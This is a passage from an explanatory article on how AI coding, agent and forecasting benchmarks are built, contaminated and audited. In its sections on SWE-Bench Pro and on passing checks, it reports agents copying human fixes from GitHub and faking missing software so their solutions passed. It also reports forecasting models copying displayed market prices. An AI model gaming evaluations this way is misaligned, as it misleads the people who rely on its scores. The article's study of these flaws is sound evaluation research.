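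OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so we know that all three had seen some of the material but not how much this raised their scores. Wu, He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect by removing the tasks whose fixes had probably been in the training data and recalculating the scores of the ten best entries on the leaderboard. On tasks of medium difficulty, most scores fell by more than 20% of their original value, which would take a score of 50% below 40%. The drop shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025.

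This comparison is weakened by the possibility that the removed tasks and the remaining ones were not equally hard. A fix that programmers later rewrote may have been in a more difficult part of the code. The smaller fall in 2025 also doesn't mean that newer models had seen less, because a model that can solve nearly every task gains little from remembering some of them.

Comparing a model's solution with the human fix doesn't establish whether the model had already seen that fix, either. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks in reorganising existing code, found that successful solutions differed substantially from the originals, and treats this as evidence against word-for-word memorisation. However, a model may remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

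### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of the original fix. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails immediately.
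- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One human fix had repaired three problems in a mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones its model often failed, and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a good programmer could fail.

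The audit gives little evidence about the opposite flaw, tests that accept bad solutions, because tasks with such tests are easy to pass and few of them would have been among the 138.

### Why an over-specific test rewards memory

A test that requires an unstated detail is very hard to pass with only the description and the code, but a model that has seen the original fix may already know the detail. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, recalling in its reasoning that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. That information is in the project's release notes, so the model did not need to remember the fix itself. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

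Tests that demand an unstated name can distort a comparison between models. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks have such tests, and that two models can each fix 90% of the bugs. The first model was not trained on the original fixes and never produces the right name, so it passes 90% of the other 70 tasks and scores 63%. The second has memorized the names for half of the 30 tasks, so it also passes 90% of those 15 and scores 76.5%, which is 13.5 points higher even though the two models are equally good at fixing bugs.

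The two flaws therefore make each other worse. Leaked fixes matter more when the tests are over-specific, and over-specific tests would mostly add noise if no model had seen the fixes. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The recommendation that lasted five months

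SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which require larger code changes and have longer descriptions. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed. The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes another audit, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Unlike OpenAI's figure, that range excludes tasks that are too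 easy to pass.

The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Overly weak tests explain some of these passes, but the agents found such tests in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers named them as the main problem in about 69. In the other cases, the model probably guessed, remembered or looked up something missing from the task description.

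*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that one leading model copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. To stop this acquired contamination, the repaired version lets the agent contact only the model itself.

Repairing the descriptions was harder. In one task, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac. The original description included an instruction to use the name of the application's folder as a fallback, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample". No system had solved this task until the researchers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems they then tried solved it.

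Such a repair can reveal the answer, because the description now includes something from the original fix. The researchers stated the behaviour that the tests check but not how the original programmers achieved it. If a test depended on how the fix was written, they discarded the task. They also had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, write a solution from the new description alone. They kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

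They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of the repairs changed only the grading setup. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks. The repaired benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It also can't show how much of their performance comes from memory, because the human-written fixes for the tasks are older than the models.

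Tasks written from scratch have no existing public fix, but their descriptions can still be vague. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose authors wrote and reviewed the descriptions themselves, were ambiguous about at least one requirement.

### Are the tests strong enough?

A weak test passes solutions that don't work. In one task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the model had to add a cache, which stores results for a program to reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

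The simplest check on a test's strength is to confirm that the human fix passes and that an unchanged program fails. Every task in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro meets this standard. It is a low standard, because most wrong solutions do change the program, and this check doesn't show whether the test would catch them.

Evaluators can also add test cases, as EvalPlus did for HumanEval in 2023. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new inputs and a program produces variations on them. A filter removes inputs that the problem does not allow, and a correct reference program supplies the expected outputs. The larger set of tests caught wrong solutions that HumanEval's original tests had accepted.

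In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did something similar for SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests never reached. The model also wrote wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then new tests to catch them. One original task involves passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The existing test used a password made of letters. Twenty-five solutions passed it but would have failed with a password stored as a number.

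The researchers collected 11,041 solutions from the 30 best agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

A lower score after adding tests doesn't prove that the old score was too high. If the solutions stay the same and each must pass every test, adding a test can't raise the score, even if the test is bad. New tests can also be over-specific. Wu, Feng and colleagues note that the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to details of the human fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them before the main experiment.

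A person often has to decide whether a rejected solution is wrong, and even then the answer may be unclear. In another study that Wu, Feng and colleagues review, researchers compared 877 accepted solutions with the human fixes by running both on the same new inputs. The two showed suspicious differences in behavior in 260 cases. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because nothing in the task specified what the program should do.

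### Planting faults on purpose

Another way to measure a test's strength is to break a correct program deliberately and see whether the test notices. This technique, called mutation testing, is standard in software engineering. A tool makes many copies of the program with one small fault in each, such as a "greater than" changed to "less than". The test's score is the share of faulty copies that it catches:

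kill rate = faulty copies that fail the test / all faulty copies that run.

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied this to RTLLM, a benchmark in which models write code that describes a computer chip's circuits. Bhadra could run 46 of its 50 designs. The median kill rate was 74%, and 33 of the 46 fell below the 95% minimum Bhadra had set. Three tests caught nothing. One of them, for a circuit that adds numbers, still passed when the tool inverted the sum.

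The weak results extended beyond small designs with few possible faults. Among the third of designs with the most faulty copies, the median kill rate was only 61%. Thirteen tests caught every fault, so the quality of the benchmark's tests varied widely.

Some changes make no difference to what a program does, so a test can't catch them, and counting them lowers its kill rate. Evaluators are therefore tempted to exclude the copies they believe behave like the original. Bhadra did this with his own set of 60 tests and at first reported that all of them met the 95% minimum. When he later ran 72 of the excluded copies, the tests caught 36, so those 36 did behave differently. After this and another correction, only 46 of the 60 tests met the minimum.

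Mutation testing also needs a correct program to start from, which can conflict with keeping answers secret. NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions to CVDP, another chip-design benchmark, so that models can't train on them. Bhadra checked 302 of its tasks and found no usable solution for any, so he could not measure how good the tests were. NVIDIA could run the measurement itself and publish the kill rates without releasing the solutions.

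The kill rate does not measure whether tests are too specific. A test that accepts only an exact copy of the human fix would catch every planted fault but also reject every other correct solution. To measure both kinds of error, an evaluator needs faulty solutions and correct solutions that differ from the human fix. The independent solutions that engineers wrote for SWE-Bench Pro V2 can serve as the correct ones.

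### Passing the check without doing the task

A model that remembers a fix still submits a program that works. Models can also pass with a program that doesn't work, either because the test is too weak or because the model has changed the conditions under which the test runs. In Dan and colleagues' experiments, some agents could not download software that their solution needed, so they made a fake version of it. These solutions passed the tests on the system where the agent had been working, but failed when the researchers copied only the submitted changes to a clean system and tested them there.

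The evaluator has to protect the scorer and check more of the result, because secrecy does not help here. Even a strong set of tests covers only what a program does, so people have to review whether the code is readable and easy to maintain.

### Computing the answer from a live system

The shop's agent may also have to report what is in the database instead of changing it. A program can then compute the correct answer during the test, as in the live order count. It uses current data instead of the new values that VeRA draws.

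*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the software company Adobe. For each question, an expert writes a reference function, a short program that computes the answer from the live system. During the test, the agent and the function run in parallel on that live system. A language model then breaks the agent's reply and the function's result into individual claims and counts how many match.

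The researchers checked the resulting verdicts against those of three experts on 53 questions. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.43 when the judge had the reference function and 0.33 when it instead had written instructions for finding the answer. With no reference, it was −0.38, worse than chance. The judge clearly needed a reference, but with only 53 questions, the difference between 0.43 and 0.33 could be due to chance.

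The study provides little evidence about live computation. Its database is artificial, and in the published example, the reference function looks up a stored description of the right answer instead of calculating it.

### What if the data changes between the two queries?

Two programs running in parallel can still read different data. Suppose the reference function counts the shop's orders at 10:00 and gets 6,350. The agent spends a few minutes finding the right table and counts them at 10:05. If a customer places an order in between, the agent correctly reports 6,351 and fails. Less often, an agent misses an order, wrongly reports 6,350 and passes.

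The risk depends on how quickly the data changes. If orders arrive independently at an average rate of *λ*, the chance of at least one new order during a gap of length *d* is

1 − e<sup>−*λd*</sup>.

The shop's count rose from 4,812 to 6,350 in 191 days, which is about eight orders a day. At that rate, a five-minute gap gives a 2.8% chance of a mismatch. In a test with 100 such questions, asked at different times, about three correct replies would fail. At 8,000 orders a day, a five-minute gap would make a mismatch practically certain, and a one-second gap would cause one about 9% of the time.

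Tamhane and colleagues don't describe a lock or snapshot that would prevent this. An evaluator has several options:

- Give the agent and the reference function the same snapshot.
- Put a time in the question, such as "How many orders came in before 10:00 today?" This works as long as nobody deletes or backdates an order.
- Run the reference function before and after the agent's work. If the two results are the same, use that answer. If they differ, discard the attempt and repeat it.

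The third option is the weakest, because a value can change and then change back, and on a busy system the two results may never agree. A snapshot also keeps the results of the agent's own queries consistent with each other. On the live system, an agent that counts all orders at 10:02 and the orders for each month at 10:05 may report monthly figures that don't add up to the total.

### Replaying a recorded world

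A snapshot makes a single run fair, but two models tested in different weeks still get different data, and the questions may also differ in difficulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) raises this last problem for tasks that depend on live online services.

An evaluator who owns the database can keep one copy and use it for every model. Often, however, the agent works with services that belong to someone else, and nobody can copy the whole of GitHub or a weather service. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, deal with this by recording the services' replies. Their benchmark uses 121 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. It works in four steps:

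1. A language model invents a realistic goal for one or more of the servers.
2. An agent pursues the goal on the live servers, and the system records every request and reply.
3. If the agent succeeds, a language model lists the effects that any solution should produce, such as a change to a file or a particular value in a tool's reply.
4. The tested models attempt the task with the recording in place of the live servers. A program checks whether they produce the listed effects.

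The researchers showed why the recording matters by repeating 246 of the original runs on the live servers. Of the 938 requests that went through, only 33% gave the same result as the original. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. For tools used by software developers, 90% of the results were unchanged, compared with 19% to 25% for searches of research papers and government sources. On the live servers, a model's score would therefore have depended on the date and the topics it happened to get.

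However, the recording contains only what the first agent asked for. If a tested model makes a request with no close match in the recording, it gets an error message, even if the request would have worked on the real server, so a model can fail because it found a new route to the goal. People who reviewed 750 results from one model agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of all verdicts, which suggests that many of the fail verdicts were too harsh. The best model solved 51% of the tasks in all three attempts, and its true ability is probably higher.

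The table compares these ways of testing an agent on changing data.

| Design | Agent and reference see the same data | All models see the same data | New routes work | Answer fixed before the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Not guaranteed | No | Yes | No |
| New snapshot for each run | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One stored copy for all runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replayed recording | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

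The two designs that give every model the same data also fix the answers in advance. Kamiński and colleagues have published their tasks, so later models may train on them, and the tasks no longer have the protection that live data offered. Evaluators can run the system again on the same servers to produce new tasks, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

An evaluator who controls the whole environment can instead choose what changes. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of each of three websites, with designs from different periods of the internet. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, so any consistent difference in an agent's score comes from the design. The design changes are repeatable, but most of the expected answers still come from a stored key.

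## Can a test use answers that nobody knows yet?

A forecasting test asks about something that hasn't happened yet, whereas the shop's live order count can be calculated from data that exist when the model replies. On 10 September, with 6,350 orders in the database, the evaluator might ask the model how likely the total is to reach 7,250 by 31 December. The model answers 60%, and the evaluator records the forecast with its date. On 31 December, the evaluator counts the orders and scores the forecast.

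The answer doesn't exist until after the model has trained and replied, so *t*<sub>A</sub> is later than both *t*<sub>C</sub> and *t*<sub>O</sub>, and neither condition for a leak holds. This is why Epoch AI, a research group that republishes results from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, says the benchmark has no risk of training contamination. The evaluator can publish every question in advance because the protection doesn't depend on secrecy.

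Useful evidence exists beforehand. The shop takes about eight orders a day, which would bring the total to roughly 7,250 by the end of the year. The test should measure how well a model finds that rate and works out how far to trust it.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 60% is neither right nor wrong, so evaluators need a score that rewards good probabilities. The most common is the Brier score,

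(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators average it over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' predictions with prices on Polymarket, a betting market. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and Good Judgment is a company that sells their forecasts. On the day before the election, the superforecasters gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance of winning, while Polymarket's prices implied 43%. He won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.325. The Democrat also won in Ohio, where the superforecasters' 85% scored 0.023 and Polymarket's 74% scored 0.068.

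The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when the forecaster reports the true chance. No forecaster can remove the second term, which is 0.25 for a coin flip but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A forecaster can therefore get a better average score just by answering questions that are more predictable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) add in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that when a test mixes both kinds of question, a moderate improvement on the coin flips can improve the average score more than perfect foresight about the rare events.

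### How ForecastBench and FutureX work

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark made up only of questions that have no known answer when forecasters submit their forecasts. Each round now has 500 questions, half of which are market questions taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and similar records.

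ForecastBench's organisers build each question set ten days before the deadline and record the current market price for every market question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the organisers start resolving forecasts 14 days after submission, and a system enters the main leaderboard after 50 days. To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, they subtract the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's.

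FutureX (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs every week and asks agents to predict an outcome instead of a probability. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes its four levels of difficulty. Questions at the easiest level offer a few options, and those at the second require a wide search for several answers. The last two levels have open-ended questions, about things that change slowly in the third and quickly in the fourth. The levels count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the score, in that order. Agents submit their predictions on Wednesdays, and the score covers only the questions that have since resolved.

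### Are models as good as human forecasters?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions, and 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions.

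The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and no recent model has answered the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets a fixed human score against systems that keep improving. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer.

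### What can go wrong before the official date

A question's outcome can be settled before its official resolution date. If the shop passes 7,250 orders on 5 December, a model that answers on 10 December can look up the total. The evaluator therefore has to check that the outcome was still open when the model answered. Even then, the outcome may have been nearly certain. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts and found that about half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

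A model can also copy someone else's forecast. A market price sums up what many people know about the answer, though it isn't the answer itself. Paleka and colleagues warn that claiming a model matches human forecasters is circular if the model has copied them. ForecastBench deliberately shows competitors the recorded price. Good Judgment cites one model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

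Dominus calculated that a system that submitted the displayed market price unchanged would score 70.93 on ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The organisers' own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have scored higher. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. Cassi's system scored about 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Each beats the price by a statistically significant margin when tested alone, but not after correcting for the 527 tests. A score close to the market's doesn't prove copying, because good forecasters will often agree.

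Evaluators can hide human forecasts, as Metaculus does with its professionals' forecasts, but a bot can still search for other markets. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market's forecast and measuring only how much each system adds to it.

Vague rules cause a different kind of error. If customers place 7,260 orders and the shop cancels 30 of them, the answer depends on whether cancelled orders count. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or disputed ways, and cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an automated system resolved. If 3% of the resolutions are wrong, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.03 instead of 0. That difference is twice the gap between the superforecasters' score on the Senate races (0.086) and Polymarket's (0.101).

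A national swing could also cause errors in all 16 of those races at once. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. This may have been one good judgement about the national mood instead of four separate ones. The Alaska race was still undecided when Good Judgment published, and a Republican win there would have raised the superforecasters' score by 0.022, which was more than their lead.

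Correlated questions can reward gambling. Suppose the answers to 20 questions all depend on who wins an evenly matched election. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25 (lower is better) whatever happens. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The gambler's average of 0.5 is worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. On a leaderboard with many entries, the winner may well be a lucky gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a different forecasting date for each, so that no single event decides the ranking.

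### Asking about the past as if it were the future

Developers who want to compare two versions of a model this week can't wait until December for the answers. They often use backtesting instead, in which the evaluator already knows the outcome and the model answers as if it were an earlier date. This gives an immediate score, but *t*<sub>A</sub> is now earlier than *t*<sub>O</sub>, and often earlier than *t*<sub>C</sub> as well.

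The choice of questions can reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another allowed this kind of shortcut. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

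Search results also leak outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues judged date filters inadequate for preventing this, and Paleka and colleagues show two ways the filters fail. First, some pages carry the wrong date or were updated later. In one search limited to January to September 2024, a result mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Second, the ranking can reflect later events even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

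Leaks in a small share of search results can still affect many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a backtest in which the system AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111, with leaks in 1.65% of search results. If the system read 20 results per question and the leaks were spread randomly, about 28% of the questions would have at least one leak.

### Can anyone measure how much training leaked?

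Leaks through training are harder to detect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the usual comparison of scores before and after the training cutoff can indicate a leak where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, then split these questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd's forecasts, although none could have memorised an outcome. A model's training data is more relevant to events soon after its cutoff, so its scores fall on later questions, as they would if answers had leaked.

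Even a faint memory of the outcome can inflate a model's score considerably. Suppose a model with no such memory would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that full memorisation would bring. In general, a model that moves a share *w* of the way to the outcome gets *w*(2 − *w*) of that improvement. The gain is largest for surprising events that the training data covered well, so an average contamination rate is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

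Zhang and Stadie propose two better ways to measure leakage. The first looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, which suggests a leak because memory of outcomes stops there, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The second compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, and subtracts the change that both share. The methods detected leaks that the researchers had planted in test models. Among leading models, they found one clear drop at a cutoff. Five other models looked suspicious in the simple before-and-after comparison but showed no significant leak at the cutoffs tested, though a small leak could have gone undetected.

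The safest backtests use events that happened after the training cutoff and a stored collection of documents instead of a search engine. *FutureSim* replays real news from January to March 2026 in order, and the best agent it tested was right 25% of the time. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that such replays restrict an agent's tools and its access to the wider web.

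### Judging research by what happens later

Some judgements that normally need an expert can also have an answer in the future. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, apply this to research. Their benchmark asks a model to predict:

- which of four new papers will receive the most citations;
- what level of recognition a paper will get at a conference, from ordinary acceptance to best paper;
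- what a researcher will work on next, for example by picking out that person's new paper from a list without names;
- how well AI models will score on other benchmarks.

For most models, the evidence stops in January 2025 and the outcomes date from November 2025. The model works in a sandbox with no network access. Programs can produce the questions and answers from public records, so the benchmark reached over 30,000 items without an expert grading each one.

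Most of these outcomes were public by the time the models ran, so Proof of Time is closer to a careful backtest than to a live forecast. The training cutoffs guard against models learning the answers in training, and the sandbox guards against models looking them up during the test. The first protection won't work for models trained on data from late 2025. The evidence supplied to the models may also contain information from after the stated cutoff. According to the paper, the citation task includes older papers' citation counts as of October 2025, months after that date.

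Access to tools and past records raised accuracy on questions about researchers from almost zero to about two thirds, and raised accuracy on citations by about ten points. It made little difference to predictions of awards. The best model predicted the correct award level for 33.6% of the 2025 papers, compared with 25% for guessing among the four levels.

Ye and colleagues call the benchmark "semi-verifiable", because anyone can check a citation count but the count is only a rough sign of a good idea. Citations also depend on how visible the authors are, and an important paper can take many years to accumulate them. A model that learned to favour famous laboratories could score well without being able to judge research.

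### What the wait costs

A live forecasting test takes weeks to produce a useful score, and some questions take years to resolve. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions for ForecastBench in July 2024, and only 57 had resolved two years later. Those 57 may be unrepresentative, because a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

A test with few questions has a wide margin of error. In the spring comparison at Metaculus, bots and professionals answered the same 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 points ahead. If results keep varying as much from question to question as they did then, a gap of 1.25 points would need about 800 questions to reach statistical significance.

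Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, either, because the outcomes are public once it ends, and new questions may be harder or easier. The superforecasters' index on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts, because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of market questions, which had risen. The difference between their Brier score and the market's stayed the same, so Dominus recommends quoting that instead.

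The method also favours subjects with clear public records. In an early ForecastBench set, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings, which have clear outcomes but little practical importance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the types still to be tested. Only one party wins, so nobody can observe what would have happened to the market if the other party had won.

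## How does judging after the fact work, and how reliable is it?

Researchers who test search engines have judged outputs after the fact for decades, because they can't write a complete answer key in advance. Nobody can read a million documents to find every one that is relevant to a question. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search tests that NIST has organised since 1992, gets around this with a method called pooling:

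1. The organisers give every team the same documents and the same questions.
2. Each team's system returns a ranked list of documents for each question.
3. The organisers take the top of each list, often the first 100 documents, and merge them into one pool.
4. An assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or irrelevant.

The scorer counts everything outside the pool as irrelevant. This does little harm to the teams that took part, because the assessors have read their top results. But researchers keep the assessors' judgments and use them to test later systems that didn't contribute to the pool.

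For example, suppose an original system's first ten results include six relevant documents, all of which the assessors read. A new system's first ten include eight relevant documents, but the assessors never read three of them because no system had returned them at the time. The scorer counts those three as irrelevant, so the new system scores 5 out of 10 and the original scores 6, even though the new system found more relevant documents. The bias is greatest against systems that work in a new way, because they find documents that the older systems missed.

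Researchers can estimate the bias by removing the documents that only one team found, rescoring that team's system and seeing how much its score drops. They can also have someone judge the new documents, but a second assessor may be stricter or more lenient than the first.

### The same systems scored twice

TREC's assessors start work without an answer key, but Ding, Botzer and Weninger tried judging after the fact on a task that already had one. For *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, they tested two entity-linking systems, E2E and REL, on eight datasets in which people had linked names to Wikipedia pages. They first scored the systems in the usual way, by checking whether each link exactly matched a human label.

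They then showed the systems' links to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A worker clicked on a highlighted name, opened the linked Wikipedia page, and then accepted, replaced or removed the link. The researchers also submitted the original human labels, as if a third system had produced them. The work cost $6,520 and produced 167,432 judgements.

The systems scored far higher the second time. Workers accepted nearly all the systems' links, including many that didn't match a label exactly. They often accepted a smaller share of the original human labels, around 90% in many of the datasets.

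Missing labels were a bigger problem than wrong ones. In the ACE2004 dataset, workers accepted 96.4% of the original labels, the highest rate among the eight datasets. But nearly 65% of all the links they accepted there were missing from the original labels. The annotators had labelled only 257 names, whereas E2E produced 1,355 links. If every link without a matching label counted as wrong, E2E's precision (the share of its links that are correct) could not have exceeded 19%.

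### Why seeing the output cuts both ways

A model's output can reveal an error in the answer key. In the shop example, the analyst's stored count is 4,812 orders. Suppose a model replies 4,790 and explains that staff entered the other 22 to test the checkout. A script marks this wrong, but a judge can look up the 22 orders and find that the analyst should have left them out.

The same explanation could also be false. A judge who doesn't open the database may accept it anyway, because it sounds like something a careful employee would notice.

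Ding and colleagues relate this to the default effect, people's tendency to accept the option in front of them. A worker who was unsure about a link could just click "verify", but replacing it meant searching for a better page. So the near-perfect scores are probably too high. The comparison between the systems and the human labels is more trustworthy, because workers saw both in the same form and had the same reason to accept them.

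The workers also agreed with one another much more than annotators usually do when labeling a text from scratch. When three workers checked the same link, two or more rejected it in under 5% of cases. But the researchers measured this only on links that both systems and the original annotators had produced, which were probably the easiest.

### Comparing two outputs

Evaluators now use several forms of judging after the fact. In pairwise preference, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a ranking, evaluators often give each model a strength and assume that a model with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability

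1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>).

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the results. A model that wins 75% of its comparisons with another is about 1.1 units stronger. The method can rank models that were never compared directly, but it assumes one number can describe each model's quality. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths fits all three preferences.

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. In a study for *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts scored images and also compared them directly. Rankings based on an expert's scores poorly matched that expert's direct comparisons. The experts also agreed more about the best and worst images when they ranked them directly than when they scored them.

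Comparing two outputs doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. If two models write useless sales summaries for the shop, the judge will still pick one as better.

### Applying a rubric

A rubric can set a minimum standard without prescribing the answer. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Many bags would do, and their prices change, so a stored answer would soon be wrong, and grading against it would mark other suitable bags as incorrect.

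Before any agent attempts a task, at least three people agree on its success criteria, an average of 7.6 per task. They divide the grading into three parts:

- Code checks whatever it can establish from the agent's submission alone, such as whether the costs add up.
- A language model compares the agent's factual claims with the web pages that the agent cites.
- Another model call scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, using the submission and the findings of the first two checks. The rubric describes what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5.

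An agent passes a task if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. The two best agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 54.55% of the tasks.

Because people write the rubric in advance, it can be wrong or incomplete before the test begins, just as an answer key can. But someone still has to decide whether an output meets the rubric, and some criteria require more judgment than others. A script can check "costs less than $75", but a judge has to interpret "weighs the trade-offs well".

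Huang and colleagues revised their rubrics after trial runs until the rubrics accepted valid alternatives and penalised known failures. This makes a rubric fairer to the kinds of output its writers have seen, but a later agent that solves the task in an unexpected way may still lose points, much as a new search system does when it returns documents outside the pool.

### Comparing with a professional's work

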